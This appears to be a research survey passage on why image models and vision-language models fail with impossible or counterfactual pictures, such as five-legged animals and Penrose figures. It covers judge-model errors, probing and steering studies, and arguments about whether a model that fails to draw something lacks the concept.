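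For comparison, Feldman and Shocher gave the same model ordinary prompts, including some that explicitly asked for a scene in the style of *Print Gallery* with a smaller copy of itself spiralling inward. The pictures were plausible but lacked the nested structure, which the model could render once a program imposed it. They judged the results by eye and do not report how often the method works. In one failure, the repetition centred on a window instead of the painter's canvas, because the centre of the spiral is fixed in advance.

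A language model that draws by writing code could supply the geometry, since a program can calculate where every corner goes. In GenOlympiad's spatial category, GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements for 28.2% of the prompts when it drew this way, more than any image model. To draw a new multibar, a language model would have to choose joints that each look right on their own and depth changes that do not sum to zero. An image model could then add materials and lighting, as long as it kept the contradiction.

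## Whether multimodal models notice that a picture is impossible

Someone who asks an image model for a new impossible figure has to check whether the drawing is impossible. Benchmarks often use a vision-language model for such checks, as do some systems that correct their own pictures. The result then depends on whether that model can tell a strange picture from an ordinary one.

### Counting the legs or recalling the number

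A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. Its vision encoder divides the picture into patches and computes an embedding for each. A language model receives these embeddings along with the tokens of the question, and uses attention to draw on both as it writes the answer one token at a time. The language model has usually learned from a lot of text first, so it already associates peacocks with two legs. *CounterCount* (2026), a counting benchmark, describes how such associations carry over into vision-language models and can outweigh the image.

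Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, describe two ways a model could answer a question about a peacock's legs. It could recognise the bird and recall the usual number, or it could find the legs in the picture and count them. Both give the right answer for an ordinary peacock. For a peacock with three legs, recall gives the wrong answer, so in a simplified version of their account

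p(correct) = p(the model counts) × p(correct when it counts)

Suppose a model counts only 10% of the time, but counts correctly in 95% of those cases. It will be right about 9.5% of the time, and a prompt that makes it count more often will help a lot. If it is correct in only 30% of the cases where it counts, no such prompt can raise its accuracy above 30%.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, showed five commercial models pictures of 91 animals to which an image editor had added a leg (23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five). The models counted the legs correctly only 2.12% of the time on average, though they made no mistakes on a set of unaltered pictures. The benchmark also covers altered logos, flags, game boards and other subjects. Average accuracy across all seven subjects was 17.05%, and 75.70% of the answers were familiar but wrong.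 *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) also finds that errors on altered pictures are often not random.

Much of the missing information seems to reach the model. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of vision encoders, and it identified the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy. The classifier may have detected traces of the editing instead of counting legs. But removing the backgrounds also raised the models' average accuracy on the whole benchmark from 17.05% to 38.14%, which suggests that they could detect more than their original answers showed.

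Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, give an example in which a chair floats in mid-air. About seven in eight of a model's sampled responses put the chair on the floor, and one described its legs as resting on the rug. Asking the model to describe the relevant detail before answering greatly reduced such errors. The right answer also turned up more often when the researchers sampled up to eight responses, but this is weaker evidence, because eight random guesses among four options would include the right one 90% of the time.

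Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained the language part of Qwen3-VL-8B on text-only examples that contradict common sense and left the vision encoder unchanged. The model's average accuracy on three picture benchmarks rose from 66.8% to 80.4%. The encoder must therefore already have been supplying enough information to answer many of the questions the model had got wrong.

### Five kinds of strange picture

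*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of strange scenes. GPT-4.1 wrote the captions and questions, FLUX.1-dev drew the pictures, and five people removed or corrected faulty examples. The benchmark, ContraSense, has 4,698 multiple-choice questions, six for each of 783 pictures. Some are about what is strange in the scene, and others are about ordinary details such as colour and number. A model gets credit for a picture only if it answers all six questions correctly.

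The table gives the percentage of correct pictures for five of the eight models. People scored 96.04% overall on the strange pictures.

| Type of picture | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.1 | 85.4 | 80.7 | 92.0 | 79.2 |
| Unlikely setting (a boat in a bathroom) | 62.3 | 55.3 | 49.2 | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| Wrong attribute (a black banana) | 58.9 | 52.1 | 43.9 | 52.1 | 38.1 |
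| Wrong size (a cat taller than buildings) | 62.2 | 52.1 | 47.2 | 50.6 | 34.8 |
| Physically impossible (a glass of water in mid-air) | 61.6 | 50.7 | 47.4 | 54.7 | 35.6 |
| Wrong state or function (a burning ice cube) | 45.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 32.7 |
| All strange pictures | 60.0 | 52.1 | 47.1 | 54.0 | 36.9 |

For GPT-4.1, scenes that break a law of physics were about as hard as scenes that are merely unlikely. All five models did worst on pictures of things in the wrong state or function. Lin and colleagues call most models' results on these pictures "near-random", but even LLaVA-NeXT-8B got all six answers right for about a third of them, which would almost never happen by guessing among five options. This group seems to contain only about 110 pictures, so its scores are less precise.

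The strict scoring makes the models look worse than they are on individual questions. A model that answered 92% of the questions correctly, with independent errors, would get all six right for only about 60% of the pictures, which is GPT-4.1's overall score. The comparison with ordinary pictures also exaggerates the difference. For those pictures, Lin and colleagues replaced the questions about strangeness with questions about common sense, such as what an object is for. Models averaged more than 95% correct on these even when shown random noise instead of the picture.

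### How the picture and the prior compete

Models sometimes rely on the picture over their prior knowledge. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of familiar objects to make, for example, a blue strawberry or a fly larger than a strawberry. They asked three small open models "What color is this strawberry?", and all three answered more than 80% of such colour questions correctly. The models had more trouble with questions like "What color are most strawberries?", where the right answer is red whatever the picture shows. Recolouring the pictures lowered accuracy on these questions from 84–87% to 38–47%.

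Much of the contrast with Vo and colleagues' results probably comes from differences between the tests. A new colour covers the whole strawberry, while an extra leg is a small detail that the model has to find and count. Golovanevsky and colleagues also used plain white backgrounds for the colour pictures, and removing the background helped models in the experiment with altered animals and logos.

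To follow the conflict inside the models, Golovanevsky and colleagues took the vector for the question's last token at each layer and applied the step that normally turns the final layer's output into word probabilities. This shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer. In LLaVA-Next, when the question was about most strawberries, the probability of "red" rose in the middle and later layers, then "blue" overtook it near the end. When the question was about this strawberry, "blue" was usually ahead by the middle layers and stayed ahead.

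They also found a way to push the answer in either direction. Let h(this) and h(most) be a layer's vectors for the two questions about the same altered picture. The steering vector is their average difference over many pictures:

S = average of [h(this) − h(most)]

Adding S at several neighbouring layers moves the model's answer towards what the picture shows, and subtracting it moves the answer towards what is generally true. Among questions the models had first got wrong, adding S changed the answer to match the picture in 92.5% of colour cases and 74.6% of size cases. Steering back towards general knowledge worked less often, in 46% to 57% of colour cases and 28% to 52% of size cases. The models therefore often encode both answers, and a fairly simple change to their internal vectors can determine which one they give.

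### Examples in the prompt

Users of commercial products cannot edit a model's internal vectors, but they can put examples in the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested whether such examples make models rely more on the picture. Before asking about a three-legged peacock, they showed the model pictures of other animals, such as a five-legged dog and an ordinary parrot, each labelled with the correct number of legs. They used similar examples for colours, shapes, the direction an object faces and the positions of two objects. Where possible, they balanced the answers and included both ordinary and altered pictures, so that the model could not succeed by copying the most common answer.

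With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy rose by 27.2 percentage points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The examples probably didn't mainly teach the models how to format an answer, because that should have raised accuracy on both kinds of picture by similar amounts. However, both models lost 6 to 7 points on counting legs on ordinary animals.

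The examples also shifted attention away from patches that the researchers' software associated with words such as "peacock" and towards patches it associated with legs. To test whether the "peacock" patches were causing errors, Wang and colleagues gave the model no examples and blocked its access to those patches while it answered. Gemma-4 31B's counting accuracy rose from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen patches helped less.

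Vo and colleagues had found that examples of altered animals did not help, and some reasoning models' responses included doubts about whether the examples were valid. Wang and colleagues used different models and different examples, so it is unclear which difference matters. They tested only models with downloadable weights.

Examples also helped less when models counted poorly, as the formula predicts. The gains were smaller for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. Examples also did not reliably help models count between 8 and 16 simple shapes, where there was no animal to trigger a prior.

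### Impossible figures and mismatched views

Models may simply be poor at recognizing geometric impossibility. *IllusionVQA* (Shahgir, Sayeed and colleagues, 2024), an early test, placed two drawings of objects side by side and asked which was geometrically impossible. It used 1,000 such images, made from 40 impossible and 20 ordinary objects. GPT-4V did best, scoring 49.7% after seeing four worked examples with written reasoning. Examples and written reasoning made Gemini-Pro substantially worse. Guessing would score 25%, and three people who each answered 200 questions got them all right.

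GPT-4V's score is probably too low a measure of its general ability, because Shahgir and colleagues removed illusions it could already describe accurately, to exclude pictures it might have memorised. By 2025, o4-mini had reached 71.49% on IllusionVQA, according to Vo and colleagues, who suspected that memory was helping. They took well-known illusions, such as two equal circles that appear to differ in size, and changed them so that the usual answer was wrong. The five models they tested answered only 23.74% of the yes-or-no questions about the changed versions correctly. These illusions involved size and angle, but a model might likewise recognise a Penrose triangle without detecting any contradiction in it.

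In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026) used three views of the same computer-generated room instead of famous figures. They erased an object, such as a chair, from the second view, filled the gap, and pasted in the same object as it appears in the third view. The object's angle in the edited picture then does not match the first view. Like the corners of a Penrose triangle, the two pictures can each look acceptable alone, but no single arrangement of the room fits both.

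The researchers labelled the objects in 615 hand-checked pairs with letters and asked which object was inconsistent. People found it 84.8% of the time, and their accuracy stayed between 80.1% and 87.3% across groups of pairs split by distance, lighting and how stable the object looked. The best model, GPT-5, scored 34.2%, compared with 7.9% for random choice. GPT-5 did best at its lowest reasoning setting and fell to 30.2% at its highest.

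Even these low scores overstate what some models can detect. When Khangaonkar and colleagues left the second view unaltered, GPT-5 still chose the target object 13.7% of the time and Qwen3-VL 8B 22.0%. The inconsistency therefore added about 20 points to GPT-5's score but less than 6 to Qwen3-VL 8B's score of 27.6%. The question also told the models that something was wrong, which made the task easier than noticing the inconsistency unprompted. In the peacock example, the familiar fact that birds have two legs suggests a wrong answer. No such fact applies here, so poor spatial perception is a more likely explanation than a strong prior.

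Newer models also have trouble combining parts of a picture into a whole. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on pictures with hidden content, such as a word formed by the shapes in a landscape. These pictures are possible, but interpreting them, like checking an impossible figure, requires more than recognising each part. The best model, GLM-5V-Turbo, averaged 29.69% across 12 kinds of picture, while seven people averaged 66.43%. GPT-5.5 scored 15.57%, below the older GPT-5.1 at 22.25%. More than half of that decline came from one task, recognising animals made of text symbols, so the lower score does not show that GPT-5.5 is worse at seeing in general. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and these results may understate what the newest systems can do.

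### Judges of impossible pictures

These weaknesses affect many of the scores for image models, because the judge models are vision-language models too. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested four judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5) by adding errors to good pictures. An image model added each error, such as a shadow pointing towards the light or a car in a scene that should have none, and people checked the results.

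When a judge scored the original and edited pictures separately, its score did not change for 32% to 56% of the errors, depending on the judge and its instructions. Errors of physics and common sense were the hardest to detect. Judges did better when they saw both pictures together, but still failed to prefer the original in 18% to 36% of cases. They sometimes mentioned an error in their written explanation without lowering the score.

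An automatic judge can make two opposite errors when a prompt asks for something impossible, such as a five-legged dog. A judge that relies on its prior will count four legs even in a correct picture and reject it, while one that relies on the prompt will count five legs on a normal dog and accept it. Automatic scores could therefore be too low or too high.

*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) gives evidence that models rely on the prior, since they often reported an essential part of an object as visible after someone had removed it. A judge with this fault could reject a correct picture of a bicycle without wheels. In CF-World, their benchmark of changed natural laws, Lei and colleagues guarded against the opposite error by warning one judge that image models often draw normal objects and telling it not to "hallucinate success". Their judges agreed fairly well with people, so detailed questions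 can work for at least some counterfactual scenes. Wording also matters, because judges have more trouble with negative questions.

When a system checks its own drawings, these errors affect which ones it keeps. Asked for a five-legged dog, it may accept a normal one if its judge relies on the prompt, or discard a correct one and keep redrawing if its judge relies on the prior. Using models from the same family to draw and judge may not help. Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four rings when Vo and colleagues asked for an Audi logo with five, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 1.96% of their counting questions about altered logos correctly.

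A model acting as judge can wrongly reject a picture that shows the requested impossibility, or wrongly accept one in which the image model drew the normal version. Overall agreement with people does not show which error is more common. Researchers could show the judge matched pairs of these pictures and report the rate of each error separately.

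## What the failures show about concepts and rendering

When a prompt asks for a dog with five legs and an image model draws four, the model may have no representation of a five-legged dog, or it may have the right information and still draw the familiar animal. Both faults produce the same picture, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

### Representing a concept and rendering it

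A model represents a concept if it has an internal state that tracks the concept, combines with the states for other concepts and affects what the model does. It renders the concept if it produces a picture that people accept as showing it.

For "red", the internal state would be a pattern of numbers that occurs when red is involved and not otherwise. The same pattern should represent red in both cups and cars, and changing it should change the picture. To render red, the model only has to produce a cup that viewers accept as red, whatever happened inside the model.

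Philosophers have proposed similar conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's version, which requires that a pattern of activity carry information about something and that the system use this information for its task. Harding also requires that the pattern can be wrong, so that its errors can explain the system's failures. The paper argues against this last condition, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still help a system succeed reliably.

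*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) turned parts of the philosopher Jerry Fodor's stricter theory of concepts into tests on a simple visual task. The networks passed the tests of whether their concepts connect to what they stand for, stay separate from one another and work in new combinations. The tests did not establish whether the networks' internal states cause their behaviour.

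Finding information inside a model is therefore not enough to show that the model has a concept. A photograph stored on a disk holds information about a scene, but nothing on the disk uses it. CLIP's negation direction falls short in another way. It is the same whatever a caption negates, so nobody has shown that it combines with other concepts.

### The argument from a failed picture

People who take a failed picture as proof of a missing concept rely on an argument like this:

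1. The model did not draw X when someone asked for it.
2. A model that had the concept of X would have drawn X when asked.
3. Therefore, the model lacks the concept of X.

Premise 1 needs more than a few attempts with one wording. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports it much better than four attempts at a horse riding an astronaut do. The researchers looked for ordinary things that particular image models fail to draw, such as bird feeders and DVD discs. To check each one, they had ChatGPT write 50 prompts, made five images per prompt and reviewed all 250 by hand. The models sometimes drew pieces of the object, such as a string for the feeder or a round hole for the disc, but generally not the whole thing.

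Premise 2 is weaker because it assumes that every step between the concept and the picture works. The prompt's wording has to activate the right internal state, the generator has to respond to that state and be able to draw the thing, and no prior can outweigh that state. Most people have the concept of a horse but could not draw one well.

The usual reply to the argument is that the model may have the information but not use it. This reply needs independent support, because otherwise it could explain away any failure, and no picture could count as evidence that a model lacks a concept.

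### Depth inside Stable Diffusion

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) looked for such support in an early version of Stable Diffusion, which learned from flat images without depth information. They used probes, simple classifiers that try to predict some property from a model's internal states. One probe predicted which parts of the picture belonged to the main object, and another predicted how far away each part was.

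The researchers generated 1,000 images, using 15 denoising steps for each, and kept 617 after removing those that were damaged, offensive or flat, such as comic art. They trained the probes on 246 images and tested them on the other 371. As a control, they trained the same probes on an untrained copy of the network with random weights.

| What the probe predicted at the last step | Trained network | Random network |
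|---|---|---|
| Main object (overlap with the label, where 1 is perfect) | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Depth (error, where 0 is perfect) | 0.47 | 0.95 |

The depth layout was readable at step 5, when the picture still looked like noise. A standard depth program working from the unfinished picture failed until step 11.

To test whether the model used this information, Chen and colleagues adjusted the internal states until the probe placed the main object somewhere else, then let the model finish the picture from the same prompt and starting noise. Over 1,855 such changes, the median overlap between the object and its intended new position was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the unchanged pictures. Changing the depth states also moved the depth of the finished picture towards the target, reducing the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

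Depth in Stable Diffusion therefore meets most of the definition of a represented concept. The model's internal states track depth and affect the picture, and the probes worked for people, vehicles, furniture and animals. A generated scene has no true depth to measure, so the labels came from other programs' estimates. The exact scores are therefore less certain than the contrast with the random network.

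These results do not show that the model can represent a Penrose triangle as impossible. The probe gives each point one depth, and differences between such depths always sum to zero around a loop, so it would miss a contradiction even if the model had encoded one. A suitable probe would predict the change in depth from each point to the next, and researchers could check whether those changes sum to zero around the triangle.

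### Concepts that a prompt cannot yet reach

It can be hard to be sure what an existing model was trained on. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training small diffusion models from scratch on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then asked the models for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. The prompts were numbers for colour and size instead of words.

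Early in training, the models drew something close to a familiar kind of circle. They tended to get right whichever of size or colour made the larger difference to the pixels, and to get the other wrong. Park and colleagues call this concept memorization. After about 8,000 training steps, some of the five runs drew small blue circles nearly every time, while others still failed.

The researchers also tested the same models in two less direct ways, by adding the component for "blue" to the internal states and by exaggerating the colour numbers in the request. Both methods consistently produced small blue circles in every run from about 6,000 steps. For a time, the models could therefore combine "small" and "blue" even though an ordinary request did not make them do so.

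The same interventions did not work earlier in training, so the model itself must have changed, and adding "blue" did not simply supply what it lacked. Park and colleagues also took the part of a finished model that processes the request and put it into earlier versions of the same model. Ordinary requests then began to work at about the same point in training as the interventions. The remaining training seems mainly to have connected requests to abilities the model already had. NegationCLIP, the text encoder that other researchers put into Stable Diffusion, lacked the advantage of having been trained together with that generator.

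Park and colleagues found a similar gap with photographs of faces. They left pictures of women wearing hats out of the training data. After two million training steps, ordinary requests for a woman in a hat still tended to produce women without hats, but changing the model's internal states produced the hats.

Another experiment tested the effect of captions that omit details, as when people label a picture of a red strawberry just "strawberry". The researchers removed "red" from some of the captions for red triangles and then asked for a blue triangle, which was not in the training data. As they removed the word more often, the triangles the model drew went from blue to purple to red. When half the captions lacked the word, an ordinary request for a blue triangle failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, while an exaggerated request succeeded in every run after about 1,000. When all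 the captions lacked it, the model drew only red triangles, as if being red were part of being a triangle.

Incomplete captions can leave a model able to draw a concept but unable to do so when prompted, or they may keep it from learning to separate that concept from the ones it usually appears with. It is impossible to tell which has happened from the red triangle alone. The experiments used tiny models and very simple concepts, so they prove that a model can have an ability that prompts fail to elicit, but not that this explains any particular failure of a commercial system.

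### Generators that match pictures with captions

Another way to test whether an image generator has a concept is to give it a task other than drawing. *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?* (Krojer, Poole-Dayan and colleagues, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion to decide which caption fits an existing picture. The method, DiffusionITM, adds noise to the picture and has the model estimate that noise using each caption in turn. A fitting caption should make the estimate more accurate.

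Let x be a picture, xₜ the same picture with noise ε added, and w a caption. With ε̂ for the model's estimate, the score is

score(x, w) = average of [‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, w)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ)‖²]

where the average covers many samples of noise and the lowest score wins. The second term is the error without any caption. It makes no difference when the model chooses among captions for one picture, but it matters a lot when the model chooses among pictures, because some pictures are easy to denoise whatever the caption says. Without this term, Stable Diffusion found the right photograph among ten similar ones 11.1% of the time, barely above chance. With it, the figure was 61.5%. The model was identical in both cases, so the first result reflected a bad test rather than missing knowledge.

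The next table gives the percentage of correct choices among captions.

| Task | Chance | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | CLIP | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 3D shapes | 50 | 67.9 | 59.5 | 64.3 |
| Captions with the same words in a different order | 25 | 37.5 | 26.3 | 30.3 |
| Attributes in photographs | 50 | 62.9 | 62.7 | 59.2 |
| Relations in photographs | 50 | 50.0 | 50.8 | 50.3 |

The last task includes choices between sentences such as "the man is wearing the shirt" and "the shirt is wearing the man". Stable Diffusion scored exactly at chance, so it failed to recognise who does what to whom as well as failing to draw it. Failing at both makes it more plausible that the model lacks a representation of these roles than bad pictures alone would.

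Even so, the text encoding may contain part of the information. Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from the CLIP family, and *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that CLIP ignores which colour belongs to which shape when it matches a caption to an image, but not within text or within images alone.

Drawing pictures from text and matching pictures to text seem to share some abilities. When Krojer and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion further on matching and mismatched pairs of pictures and text, its matching improved. On 105 difficult prompts, people also judged the retrained model's pictures closer to the text almost twice as often as the original's. But SDXL, a newer version, unexpectedly scored below Stable Diffusion 2.1 on most of the matching tasks.

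Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) offer a likely explanation for results of this kind in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*. They had three versions of Stable Diffusion generate pictures, and three people picked out the correct ones. Each version then had to match those pictures to captions. A version that drew a type of scene well usually also recognised it well in its own pictures (correlation 0.77). Accuracy fell on pictures by the other versions, most of all for the newest version, Stable Diffusion 3, which lost up to 38 percentage points on scenes with two objects.

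An unfamiliar style of picture can therefore make a model appear to lack knowledge it has. Jeong and colleagues showed this by changing how much each noise level counted towards the score, using 5% of the data to choose the weights. Stable Diffusion 3's accuracy rose from 63% to 98% on a test of which attribute belongs to which shape. These few weights could hardly have added the ability to match attributes to shapes, so most of the information must already have been in the model's noise estimates.

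The tests on a model's own pictures mainly used correct ones, though, and some kinds of correct picture were scarce. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, placed two objects correctly in only 6 of 400 images. The tests therefore provide little evidence about scenes that a model never draws correctly, which are the ones that matter for the argument from a failed picture.

### When the words are right and the picture is wrong

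When researchers asked GPT-4 for an elephant with no tusks, it drew one with tusks and described it as "an elephant without tusks, standing in its natural habitat". Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues (2024), in *Negation Blindness in Large Language Models*, call failures like this the "NO syndrome". They gave GPT-4, Gemini and Copilot five prompts containing "no", five times each. In English, GPT-4 got 76% of the pictures wrong, Gemini 60% and Copilot 80%. GPT-4 and Copilot also failed often in Hindi and French.

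In text, however, the chatbots complied every time Nadeem and colleagues told them to describe the Earth without mentioning the word. This looks like a concept that the system represents but does not render. The reply about the elephant is poor evidence for that, because the language model wrote it without checking the picture and could have just repeated the request. The language model and the image generator were also largely separate. A system can have a concept in one part and lack it in another, so "the model" in the argument has to mean something more specific than the whole product.

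Huang and colleagues studied pictures in which a tiger appears because the prompt says the coach is "as fierce as a tiger". They trained probes on the text encoders' vectors for words such as "tiger" to distinguish these prompts from versions that really call for a tiger, such as "The coach is standing next to a tiger". They report that the encoders' output contained the information needed to tell the two apart, except for prompts that depend on someone's point of view.

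A probe could succeed at this by detecting a phrase such as "as fierce as", without any information about what should be visible. But Qwen-Image's text encoder is a vision-language model that can answer questions, so Huang and colleagues also asked it whether the thing would be visible in the picture. They conclude that the encoder can tell it should not be visible, and that the generator draws it anyway. This is among the clearest evidence that a model can have the relevant information and still not use it in the picture.

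Unified models handle both text and images, so they might be expected to close the gap. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap with 646 questions that a model can answer either in words or with a picture, for example by naming a person or drawing him. A language model marked the answers and agreed with people on 92% of a sample of 200. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the eleven models.

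| Model | Knowledge: text | Picture | Both | Reasoning: text | Picture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 88.2 | 58.5 | 52.2 | 35.7 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Show-o2 | 86.3 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 22.4 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 87.8 | 36.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 94.6 | 62.6 | 59.2 | 61.3 | 30.5 | 12.8 |

Lower scores for pictures are unsurprising, because drawing a person takes more skill than naming one. The overlap between correct text answers and correct pictures is more informative. If a model used the same stored facts for both, it should rarely get the picture right when it gets the text wrong. BAGEL's knowledge scores imply that its picture was correct for about 59% of the questions it answered correctly in text and 53% of those it got wrong. The second figure is rough because few text answers were wrong, but the small difference gives little sign of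 shared knowledge.

Wang and colleagues tested this directly by teaching models about 100 new or altered associations, such as calling a microwave oven a "rice cooker". Training the text side of BAGEL or OmniGen2 sharply improved its answers but left its pictures almost unchanged, and training Show-o to draw had the opposite effect. Show-o's text score levelled off at about 0.8 after a few thousand steps, while its picture score took much longer to approach that level. They tested on only a fifth of the examples, so the exact scores are based on about 20 items.

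Niu and colleagues, who devised the task in which letters stand for animals, ran a similar test. They attribute wrong pictures to missing facts, failed reasoning or a failure to transfer the answer to the generator. Models struggled to draw facts newly added to their text side, but did better when they wrote out their reasoning first. *GIR-Bench* (2025), which tests reasoning through pictures, attributes the gap partly to the narrow connection between the language model and the generator in systems such as BAGEL. Another suggested cause is a shortage of training data that shows reasoning alongside intermediate pictures.

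The gap also exists in the other direction. In *What Generation Knows*, Ru, Lian and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that six unified models use to draw with those they use to interpret pictures. They used 2,084 pairs of pictures that differ in one object, attribute, count or relation. To correct for the effect of pixel changes alone, they made a control for each pair that altered the same area by the same amount without that difference in content. The drawing vectors responded more strongly in every model and for every kind of change, though the difference was smallest for counts.

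That shows only that the drawing side preserves details, as a stored photograph does. Ru and colleagues then trained the models to use those details when answering questions, which raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 to 6.0 percentage points more than ordinary training on the same data. The models therefore had useful information about pictures that they had not been using in their text answers. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) cites work by Han and colleagues reporting that transfer between the two sides also varies with the concept.

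Researchers disagree about how common hidden knowledge is, even in language models. *Structured but Silent* (2026) lists several studies in which internal states tracked the truth while the model's answer was wrong. But the full title of *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) ends with "Mostly Not". Researchers should demonstrate a gap between internal states and output in each case rather than treat it as the default explanation.

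### The argument from a correct picture

The opposite argument starts from a success. If a model drew X, and only a model with the concept of X could have drawn it, then the model has the concept. The second premise is again the doubtful one.

A flawless Penrose triangle is weak evidence that a model represents impossibility, because the model may have memorised a famous drawing. Copying would not prove that the concept is missing either, since a geometer who understands the triangle can also copy it. Park and colleagues' small blue circles are better evidence for a general ability, because the combination was not in the training data. Outsiders cannot establish that a combination is new to a commercial system whose training data are secret.

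Another objection is that a picture can be right by accident. All three chatbots tested by Nadeem and colleagues correctly drew a mosque with no worshippers and a room with no furniture, although they usually failed to remove an elephant's tusks. Empty mosques and rooms are common subjects for photographs, so these pictures could be correct even if the word "no" had no effect. Gemini's results on the reasoning questions raise the same doubt. Its picture was correct for 30.5% of the questions, but its picture and written answer were both correct for 12.8%, so more than half of its correct pictures came with a wrong written answer. Some of those pictures may have been correct by luck, or the marking may have been lenient, though Gemini could also have worked out some answers only when drawing.

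*The Generative AI Paradox* (West and colleagues, 2023) makes the more general claim that models can produce things they do not understand. For people, understanding usually comes before the ability to produce expert work. For models, the paper proposes, production depends less on understanding. If g measures how well someone produces answers to a task and u how well they understand it, the hypothesis is

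if g(human) = g(model), then u(human) − u(model) > ε

where ε is a reasonably large margin. West and colleagues measured understanding by having models choose the right answer from several candidates and answer questions about generated material. In 10 of 13 language tasks, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 produced better answers than people but was worse at choosing among answers.

The evidence about pictures is weaker. Midjourney drew them, but other models, including CLIP and BLIP-2, interpreted them, so a failure by CLIP to identify the right picture is not evidence about what Midjourney represents. The researchers also assumed that ordinary people would draw worse than Midjourney, without asking anyone to draw. Even the models were less accurate at drawing than at choosing. The results support only the conclusion that image models in 2023 drew impressively compared with how poorly the models paired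 with them interpreted pictures. Jeong and colleagues used the same model for drawing and interpreting, and found that the two abilities rose together, at least for familiar pictures.

Human examples also show why both arguments need further evidence. A child can trace a Penrose triangle line by line without noticing that it is impossible, so rendering the figure does not require representing its impossibility. An adult who knows some geometry can explain why nothing is both round and square, but cannot picture or draw such a shape. The adult fails despite having both concepts and understanding their combination, and that understanding is how they know that no drawing will work.

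*Shades of Zero* (2025) found that people intuitively separate merely impossible events from inconceivable ones, although they rate both as having almost no chance of happening. Language models seem to make a similar distinction, and *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports that their internal states distinguish such categories better than the probabilities they give to sentences do. The same paper suggests that people may tell the two apart by trying to imagine the event, but nobody has established this. Both studies concern sentences, so they do not show that an image generator receives or uses the distinction.

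### Tests that could separate the explanations

Two experiments together could narrow down why a model fails to draw something. In the first, the model matches captions to two pictures that differ only in the concept being tested, such as a four-legged dog and a five-legged dog. In the second, researchers strengthen the relevant internal state and see whether the picture changes.

| Explanation of the failure | Matching captions to pictures | Drawing after the intervention |
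|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the concept | Chance | Still fails |
| The prompt does not activate the concept | Chance | Succeeds |
| A prior outweighs the concept | Above chance | Succeeds |
| The generator lacks the skill to draw it | Above chance | Still fails |

Real results would be less clear. The matching test can fail because the pictures have an unfamiliar style, so researchers should use several styles and adjust the scoring as Jeong and colleagues did. An intervention may also supply the missing content itself. To check for this, researchers can try the same intervention on an early training checkpoint, where it should fail if it depends on the model already having the concept. Rewording the prompt is an easier check, but it produced small gains in CF-World, and such results can be hard to interpret.

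To study negation, researchers could start with prompt pairs like those of Gautam and colleagues, such as "a desk with a lamp" and "a desk without a lamp", and add the plain prompt "a desk" as a control. They could then probe the model's internal states at each stage for the paired prompts. If the difference between the pair is clear in the encoder but fades inside the generator, they would know where to intervene.

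Researchers could have a model draw new impossible loops of bars and a matched possible version of each. They could then probe the model's internal states for changes in depth, to see whether those changes fail to sum to zero around the impossible loop or whether the model produces the figure as a flat pattern. To show that the model uses those states, researchers would have to change them and find that this turns the possible figure into the impossible one.

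Unified models allow another kind of intervention. In *The Elephant in the Question* (2026), the model first processes a text without drawing. The researchers then substitute one of its internal states for a single token in a separate request for a picture. According to the full title, unified models "picture the concepts behind their answers". The method could help explain why models fail to draw the effects of changed natural laws. A model could work out in text that water is frozen at room temperature under a changed law, and researchers could move the resulting state into a neutral drawing request. If ice appeared, the state would carry the conclusion in a form that the generator can use, and the usual failure would lie in getting that conclusion to the generator. States from unrelated texts would serve as a control.

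Outsiders can't do any of this with commercial systems whose internal states are closed to them. *Edit Spillover as a Probe* (2026) instead studies what image editors change beyond the part they were told to edit. If a user asks an editor to remove a lamp and the lamp's glow also disappears from the wall, the system has connected the two. This test can show that a model treats things as related, but not which internal state is responsible or whether the picture simply follows a common pattern.

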